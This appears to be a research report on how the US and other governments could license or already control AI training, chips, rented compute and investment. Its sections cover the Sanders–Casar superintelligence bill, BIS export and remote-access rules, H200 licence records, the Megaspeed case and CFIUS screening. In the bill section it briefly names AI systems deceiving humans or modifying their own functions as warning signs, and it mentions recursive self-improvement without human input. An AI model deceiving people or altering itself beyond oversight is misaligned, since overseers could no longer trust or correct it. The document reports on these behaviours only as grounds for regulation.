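The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to the bill's section-by-section summary, cited in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The EU asks for notice at the same threshold. The department's secretary could change the criteria later, according to *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (The News International).

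Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no fixed end date. The president nominates cabinet secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving it unstaffed. The bill's supporters might accept that risk, but developers would have good reason to want a deadline.

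News reports differ on what would need approval after the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, mentions approval only before deployment, while The News International describes permits to train. The more detailed accounts suggest that the bill controls both training and deployment. Stan reports that a company would have to obtain a charter from the department before developing or selling advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models, and that the models would need approval before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would also require companies to submit plans before development.

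Under the bill, a company would get a charter, submit a plan, train the model and then ask to release it. This amounts to prior approval of training, because the company would need the government's consent before doing any advanced development. The reports leave open whether the department would also have to approve each plan before the run could start. If the charter alone were enough, it would work like a driving licence, and the company could start each run without further approval. Requiring approval of each plan would catch a dangerous run by a generally responsible company, but any delay at the department would also delay training.

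The ban on superintelligence has no compute threshold. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few would meet only the first description. Under both descriptions, the ban also covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

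A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, but may not know whether the model is illegal until testing it. To address this, the bill also restricts systems that show warning signs, which Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Deception is the hardest of these to apply, because even a chatbot that bluffs in a game deceives its opponent. The department would need to define how serious or deliberate the deception has to be.

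Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their authorisation, intellectual property and other assets. The News International adds that employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. These penalties are severe enough to matter to very rich companies, which might treat an ordinary fine as a cost of doing business.

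### Bills that let developers train without permission

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would restrict the deployment of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but would not require permission to train them. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over details of the model and its training. According to the U.S. Senate text, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million per day.

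The programme would include classified tests and deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards, according to CongressDocket. Developers would then receive formal reports on the risks. The ban on deployment would apply only to developers that don't take part, so one that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release its model. Congress would have better information when it decided whether to require real approval, which is how Belfield expected regulation to develop.

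The minimum fine is also small for the largest companies. At that rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A court could impose more, but the minimum alone would not deter a developer that wanted to train quickly.

The FRONTIER Act, Senator Mark Warner's bill and Anthropic's draft legislation also would not require permission to train. Judging by its defined terms, a Republican proposal in the House appears to rely partly on outside reviewers. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office defines "large frontier developer" and "independent verification organization".

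OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it said developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training continues. Developers could do this at the halts for testing suggested earlier, showing at each one why it is safe to go on. This would amount to prior approval if a public authority had to accept the safety case before training could continue, but not if the developer only had to write it and keep it on file.

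### Who supports permission to train, and who opposes it?

Sanders argues that letting companies build more advanced products is irresponsible when their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. His comparison is a good argument for binding rules, but many industries have binding safety standards without requiring a permit for each new product.

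Casar has a stronger reason to regulate development itself. He says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A company could do this internally, so a government that reviewed only releases might learn of it too late.

Some employees of the leading laboratories support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", the Los Angeles Times reports. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, and said he was not speaking for his employer. These employees see the technology up close and have some reason to stay quiet, so their warnings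 deserve attention. But those who signed are a self-selected group, so their support doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

Some people share the sponsors' concern but disagree with their remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but American developers would have to pause without waiting for other countries to commit to doing the same.

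Trump opposes restraint mainly because he sees AI as a race with China. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. But Reagan did not disarm alone while negotiating, so the example is a better argument for a treaty than for an immediate American pause.

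Other opponents distrust the regulator. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, worries that approval would become political. Blaze Media's opinion column *Bern notice* makes the same objection. It also cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, but concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. The risk of political decisions is a more serious objection than the comparison with Amtrak, because a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would have power over a few very valuable companies. An independent board like ControlAI's would reduce that risk but not remove it.

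Free-market critics add that licences protect companies that are already large. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made this argument in 2023 against licensing powerful models and data centres. The argument is strongest at low thresholds, because preparing an application and waiting for the answer would be a noticeable expense for a start-up that spends $15 million on a training run, but a minor one for a company that spends billions. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, almost every applicant could afford it.

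### Prospects after the midterms

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Associated Press considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The sponsors had already said that the bill should be a top priority if this happened. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has since said that a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should lead the party's agenda "on day one".

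The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, remain in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority could hold hearings on the bill and perhaps pass it in the House, if moderates agreed. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Sanders's other major AI bill, which he introduced in March 2026 to halt construction of new data centres, faces the same obstacles.

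A requirement to get permission before training is therefore unlikely to become federal law while Trump is president, unless an accident or something else changes his mind. Compulsory testing has a better chance. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a sponsor from each party, and ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. In his June order, Trump accepted that the government should see frontier models before the public does, so making that review compulsory would be a much smaller step for him than licensing the training run.

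## How do governments already license AI chips and rented computing power?

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to some chips that foreign data centres rent out. An American company can fill a data centre in Texas with AI chips without a licence, but it needs one to send the same chips to a Malaysian cloud company. The US government does not allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips to customers in Beijing.

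These licences control who obtains compute abroad. Officials ask whether a chip could help a foreign military or whether the buyer might pass it on, but never have to decide whether a training run is safe. The licences are therefore good evidence of how a government handles applications, sets thresholds and enforces conditions, but not of how well it could judge a model.

### How a chip licence works

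The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that need licences. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The list sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so the TPP stays the same. A limit in TPP therefore avoids the precision problem that limits in FLOP/s have.

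The exporter applies to BIS and names the buyer and the final user. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and an interagency committee takes up cases on which the agencies disagree. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a good reason to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption.

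US controls still apply to a chip after it arrives abroad. A foreign owner who sends it to another country, or transfers it to someone else in the same country, may need a new licence. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, but US rules cover them because the factories use American technology. The rules also still apply to a chip after it is put into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

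An exporter can lose a sale because a licensing decision takes too long, even if the application is never refused. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to answer applications in 2023. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* that by August 2025 officials were describing the backlog as the worst in more than 30 years, and attributed it partly to the departure of experienced staff. An authority that licensed training runs would risk similar delays, which would affect a developer that releases a new model every few months more than they affect most exporters.

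### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A year later BIS changed the performance limits and required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell to China under the limits.

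Licensing policy can change quickly, as it did for Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July officials told Nvidia that they would grant the licences. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Trump's team had insisted the H20 was not part of its trade talks with China, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip". Nvidia's sales had depended partly on what China would offer in return, including rare-earth minerals, which Nvidia could not have changed by adding safeguards.

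The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further. It set up worldwide licensing, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies from 18 favoured countries, including Japan, Germany and the UK, got easier access, and many other countries got a fixed allowance of TPP. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, could use an exception, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced models. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody knows whether BIS could have handled the applications.

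In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. BIS put the policy into a rule the next month. Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) mix security with industrial policy. An exporter must certify that the sale won't take chips or factory capacity away from American customers. For each type of chip, it may ship to China and Macau no more than 50% of the number it ships for use in the United States, so if it ships 600,000 H200s to American users, it can ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely,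 and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The US government also takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. This gives it a financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

In March 2026, press reports described a draft rule that would again have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The rule BIS issued in November is much narrower, and a data centre in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a licence.

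### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to close this route. BIS also says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

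A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a company with its headquarters in a restricted country. The restricted countries are China, 23 others under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, and Macau, which the rules list separately. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips concerned added together:

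12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

For newer equipment, the limit is a little over four racks of 72 Blackwell chips each. In a year, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's notification threshold. They would take about 32 years to complete the 100,000-chip example run from the first section.

Suppose a large data centre company in Norway rents out H100s. The table shows how the new rule would apply to several of its contracts.

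| Contract | Aggregate TPP | Licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips for a Beijing company | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 chips at one site and 400 at a linked site for that company | 14.2 million | Yes |
| The same chips at two sites that are not linked | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | No |
| 900 chips for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 900 chips for a French company that trains models for a Beijing company | 14.2 million | Yes |

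Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital connections, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator could separate its sites to stay under the limit. Its customer would find it hard to train one large model across them, but could still use them for smaller experiments or to serve its own users. The limit is therefore better at preventing large training runs than at restricting a company's total compute.

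The limit is less clear when one site serves several Chinese customers. The National Law Review describes it as compute for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, the Norwegian company could rent 700 chips to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Just two such contracts would exceed the limit if BIS counts the customers together.

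The ownership test is based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers customers from other countries, such as the French company in the table, if they train or provide models for a Chinese company, but a data centre might have trouble finding out who its customer is working for.

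The rule makes suppliers do much of this checking. Because the duty depends on what a supplier knows, a supplier might otherwise avoid it by not asking questions. BIS therefore expects suppliers to get records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide these records, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

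The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. If the Norwegian company installs 5,000 chips for European customers and two years later offers 900 of them to a Beijing company, it needs BIS approval. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement in writing. A domestic authority that approved a data centre for serving customers could similarly require new approval before the owner trains a frontier model there. This would be harder to enforce than the BIS rule, because a contract shows who the customer is but may not show what the customer is computing.

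BIS faces that harder problem in one exception. A data centre may provide a Chinese customer with more compute than the limit without a licence if the customer uses it only to recommend products or content, for example in a shopping app. The supplier has to give BIS details of the customer, the compute and the checks it made. The exception would not apply if the customer also used the chips to generate text or images, so somebody would have to know what was running. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by giving such operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

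Other data centres already above the limit also have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they could "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to any operator that plans to buy more American chips, but much less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial for direct sales of the most powerful chips to China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting Nvidia's newest chips abroad than of buying them. The rule is too new to tell whether BIS will treat the applications differently in practice. It also requires licenses for the movement and use of chips rather than for the rental itself, and people dispute whether current law gives BIS enough authority for this. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let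 Commerce license remote access directly.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the size of the order or the nationality of the data centre's customers. The US sees a higher risk of smuggling in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report on the parties, the chips and their destination. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the approval that a Malaysian rival would need.

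### Nearly 880,000 approvals and very few deliveries

The H200 licences show unusually clearly how approval works in practice, because Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records in November 2026. Since December 2025, companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The H200 is as fast as the H100, and AMD's MI325X is somewhat faster, so the approved chips amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about half the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

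Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, and ByteDance for about as many. The ride-hailing company DiDi could buy nearly 100,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Alibaba was allowed 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

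None of these chips had shipped by 11 May. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 deliveries had begun but were "very few". By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Anyone who judged China's access to compute by the number of licences would have greatly overestimated it.

Sales also depend on the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. A company with an American licence could therefore still be unable to buy. The records released in Washington don't show how much of the delay came from the Chinese government and how much from the American conditions.

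Critics say Commerce should never have given the approvals. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for about 31% of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review. The House Select Committee on China (2025) had already challenged part of the case for the policy, officials' reported belief that a Huawei system performed as well as one of Nvidia's best. The committee pointed out that Huawei achieves this by linking more chips that are individually weaker.

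Commerce replies that its licensing follows the January rule, which it says added significant security requirements. Nvidia says the licences had strict conditions and limited volumes. The records show how many chips each buyer could purchase but not why officials agreed, so they can't settle the argument. They also show that BIS hadn't approved most of what companies asked for, though some of those applications may still have been pending.

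Licence applications are normally confidential, and Mast had to use special powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish these records. By then, six months had passed since the last approvals in them, so the public could not have objected in time.

### What Megaspeed shows about enforcement

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. BIS began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce reviews licence applications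 for all seven with a presumption of denial.

The allegation that Megaspeed sent chips to China remains unproven, and the company says it operates lawfully and follows US export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. He said Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after inspectors were unable to check some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", and said in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone. This explanation obviously serves Nvidia's interests, but it also describes a real weakness of any rule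 that relies on suppliers, who know the first buyer much better than the third.

The timing of the listing raises questions about political discretion. Commerce acted 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. By then, Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy, an accusation that China calls groundless. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Bessent had also complained publicly that Commerce still hadn't listed the company.

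*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. None of this proves improper influence, and investigators can have good reasons not to alert a suspect. But without a deadline or public reasons for waiting, outsiders can't tell whether officials are being cautious or favouring a company.

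Commentators also disagree about how much the listing changes. McGuire argues that it will have almost no effect because Commerce left out a designation that extends the Entity List to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers the advanced chips. For those chips, the listing means that BIS will deny Megaspeed licenses by default, while it reviews applications for other companies in Singapore case by case. McGuire's criticism is therefore more convincing for weaker chips than for the most advanced ones.

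### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon limit the discretion BIS used for the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026. As introduced in the House, the bill would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports. Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

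The stricter version introduced in the U.S. Senate in April, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would cancel existing licences for covered chips going to China. It would also in effect impose a temporary moratorium by requiring BIS to refuse new applications within one business day until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

The bill has kept changing as Congress negotiates its annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the latest version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. A second measure, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

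On 3 December the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to include both measures in the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The White House could still press for changes before the two chambers vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

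## How do governments already screen capital flowing into AI?

Governments screen investment in AI mainly when the money crosses a border. The United States limits what Americans may invest in Chinese AI developers (outbound screening) and reviews foreign purchases of American companies (inbound screening). Britain, the EU and China also have inbound screening. Officials assess whether a deal threatens national security, usually because of who the investor is, rather than whether the company's next training run would be safe.

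### American money going to China

The US Treasury's outbound investment programme, in effect since 2 January 2025, bans some investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI and requires investors to report others. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone else in the United States. A company outside China also counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it.

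The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) argues that American investors bring management help, contacts and prestige as well as money. The programme therefore covers share purchases, joint ventures and new operations in China, but it covers a loan only if the lender gets something like a share of the profits or a board seat. An American bank can still make an ordinary loan to a Chinese AI developer. A domestic rule with that exception would miss much of the borrowing and leasing that AI developers rely on.

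For AI, the investor's duty depends on how much compute the Chinese company used and what the system is for. The examples below assume the company's shares don't trade on an exchange.

| What the Chinese company develops | What an American investor may do |
|---|---|
| A shopping chatbot trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Invest freely |
| A general model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Invest, but notify the Treasury |
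| A small model for testing network security | Invest, but notify the Treasury |
| A biology model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | Not invest |
| A general model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Not invest |
| A small model for choosing military targets | Not invest |

For general models, investors must give notice above 10^23 FLOP and are barred from investing above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU requires only notice. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000 to $210,000, so the notification rule covers quite small start-ups. An American fund cannot buy into a Chinese developer that has passed 10^25 FLOP, but it can finance a training run of any size in California.

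The programme involves very little approval. Investors work out for themselves which rule covers a deal, and they have until 30 days after closing to notify the Treasury, so officials may learn of it only after the company has the money. An investor can apply only for a national-interest exemption for a prohibited deal, which the Treasury may grant with binding conditions. This spares the government a queue of applications, but no official has to check the compute figure before the investor pays.

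Investors may not know the figure either. The rule expects them to make a reasonable inquiry, for example by questioning the company, seeking assurances in the contract and treating evasive answers as a warning. A start-up that wants American money has a reason to report 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25, and an outsider who knew only which chips it used and when could easily miss the difference.

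A fund that illegally buys a $50 million stake could face a civil penalty of up to $100 million, twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could make it sell the stake. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The exceptions are wide. An American pension fund can buy a Chinese developer's publicly traded shares, even if the developer trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, as long as the fund gets only the usual rights of a minority shareholder. Investors can also put up to $2 million into a pooled fund as limited partners, who supply money but don't manage the fund. Those who invest more also qualify if the fund promises in a contract not to use their money for covered deals.

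The programme began under a presidential emergency order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress put it into law on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela while under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered and requires the Treasury to look for deals that investors did not report.

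None of these changes applies yet. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains that the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, after public comment. The 2024 rules remain in force until then. Congress authorised $150 million for the programme in each of two years. Each year's amount is more than three times the roughly $45 million that Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) gives as the 2025 budget of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States.

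### Foreign money coming into the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers, some smaller stakes in sensitive companies, and purchases of land near military and other sensitive sites. It is a group of federal departments that the Treasury chairs.

Most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are voluntary. An investor must file for certain stakes in companies that make critical technologies, and for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. Other investors often file anyway because CFIUS can open a review of a deal after it closes. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government won't normally reopen it unless someone gave false information or broke the conditions of the clearance. A licensing authority for AI could attract voluntary applications in the same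 way, if its approval protected developers from a later order to stop.

An investor can submit either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which gets a 45-day review. If officials need longer to review a notice, they can add a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days. The president then has 15 days to decide any case CFIUS refers to him. The longest case should therefore take 120 days from the day CFIUS accepts the notice.

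In practice a review can take much longer. If the parties and CFIUS can't agree on conditions in time, they can withdraw the notice and file a new one, which restarts the review period. According to CFIUS, investors withdrew 61 of the 207 full notices they filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but were not among the top three nationalities when CFIUS counted each deal once. That suggests they had to refile unusually often, so the legal deadline protected them less.

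The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government. Funding gaps in late 2025 and early 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total and delayed the acceptance of new cases. A gap like that would be very expensive for a developer with a cluster ready to start training, although a statute could let the authority use applicants' fees to keep operating.

CFIUS refuses few deals. Of the 207 full notices, it investigated 114 and cleared 15 with agreements to reduce the security risk. The president prohibited two deals, and investors abandoned another seven, either because CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve its concerns or because the investors rejected the conditions it offered. These nine deals are about 4% of the full notices. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the number of deals effectively blocked rose in 2025, possibly because investors filed more sensitive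 ones.

CFIUS can impose extensive conditions on how a company operates. It has required companies to keep certain facilities in the United States, restrict who can enter them, separate computer networks, and appoint a government-approved security officer. Some companies need the government's consent before they move stored data. Officials can inspect sites and require outside audits. An AI authority could use many of the same conditions to protect a model from theft, but it could not use them to determine whether the model was dangerous.

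CFIUS doesn't report AI deals separately. Only six of the full notices in 2025 involved businesses in its computing infrastructure and data processing category, and AI developers could also appear under software or research. So the figures are better evidence of how an approval system handles cases than of how much foreign money it keeps out of AI.

### Britain also reviews domestic buyers

The UK's National Security and Investment Act requires government approval before anyone, British or foreign, takes a stake of more than 25% in a company doing specified work in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A purchase made without the required approval is legally void.

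Officials have 30 working days after accepting a notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 30 working days, and officials can extend it by 45. In 2025–26, officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). A difficult case could therefore last 116 working days, or more than five months.

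| | United States, 2025 | UK, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 (207 full notices, 140 declarations) | 1,324 |
| Investigated or called in | 114 | 60 |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Blocked | 2, plus 7 abandoned over security concerns | 1 |

The British government received far more filings than CFIUS, mainly because notification is often compulsory. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that 1,135 of the 1,324 notifications were mandatory. According to Bristows, officials called in only 54 of the 1,220 notified deals they reviewed, plus six that nobody had notified. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that final orders, which impose conditions or block a deal, fell from 17 to nine.

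That may still be worthwhile if those nine were serious, but it is a good reason to define the duty to file narrowly. Goodwin reports that the government has proposed fewer compulsory notifications for AI and more for data centres. This would probably suit the industry better, since many companies use AI in some form but few own large data centres.

### The EU and China

The EU's 2019 screening regulation helps member states share information about foreign investments but does not require them to screen any. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a revision that requires every country to have a screening system covering sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors. Each government still decides whether to allow an investment on its territory.

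China's security review is closer to prior approval. Under rules in force since January 2021, foreign investors must declare certain deals before making them, including purchases that would give them control of companies with important information technology. Officials have 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a special one, and they can extend the special review. The investor may not go ahead in the meantime.

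Chinese officials have other powers over AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, the developer of an AI agent. The next month, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and investment abroad, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

### The deals that nobody proposes

The American and British figures leave out investors who gave up before filing. Suppose the prospect of a CFIUS review led foreign investors to drop 30 purchases in a year. The annual report would still show nine blocked deals, although screening had prevented 39. Start-ups could suffer more than large companies, because a start-up with two months of cash left can't wait four months for an answer and might have to accept a lower price from a domestic investor.

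A researcher could estimate how many deals screening deters by comparing foreign investment in newly screened industries with investment in similar unscreened ones, before and after the rules changed. The cause of any difference might still be unclear. Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2018, soon after China tightened its own limits on companies investing abroad, so either change could explain a later fall in Chinese purchases. Governments also tend to screen industries that already worry them, and investors may be avoiding those industries for the same reasons.

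Another problem with outbound screening is that a Chinese developer that loses an American investor may find the money elsewhere. The ban then reduces the developer's resources only if the American investor offered something the replacement can't, which is why the Treasury's argument about contacts and management help is important.

### A domestic company with its own cash

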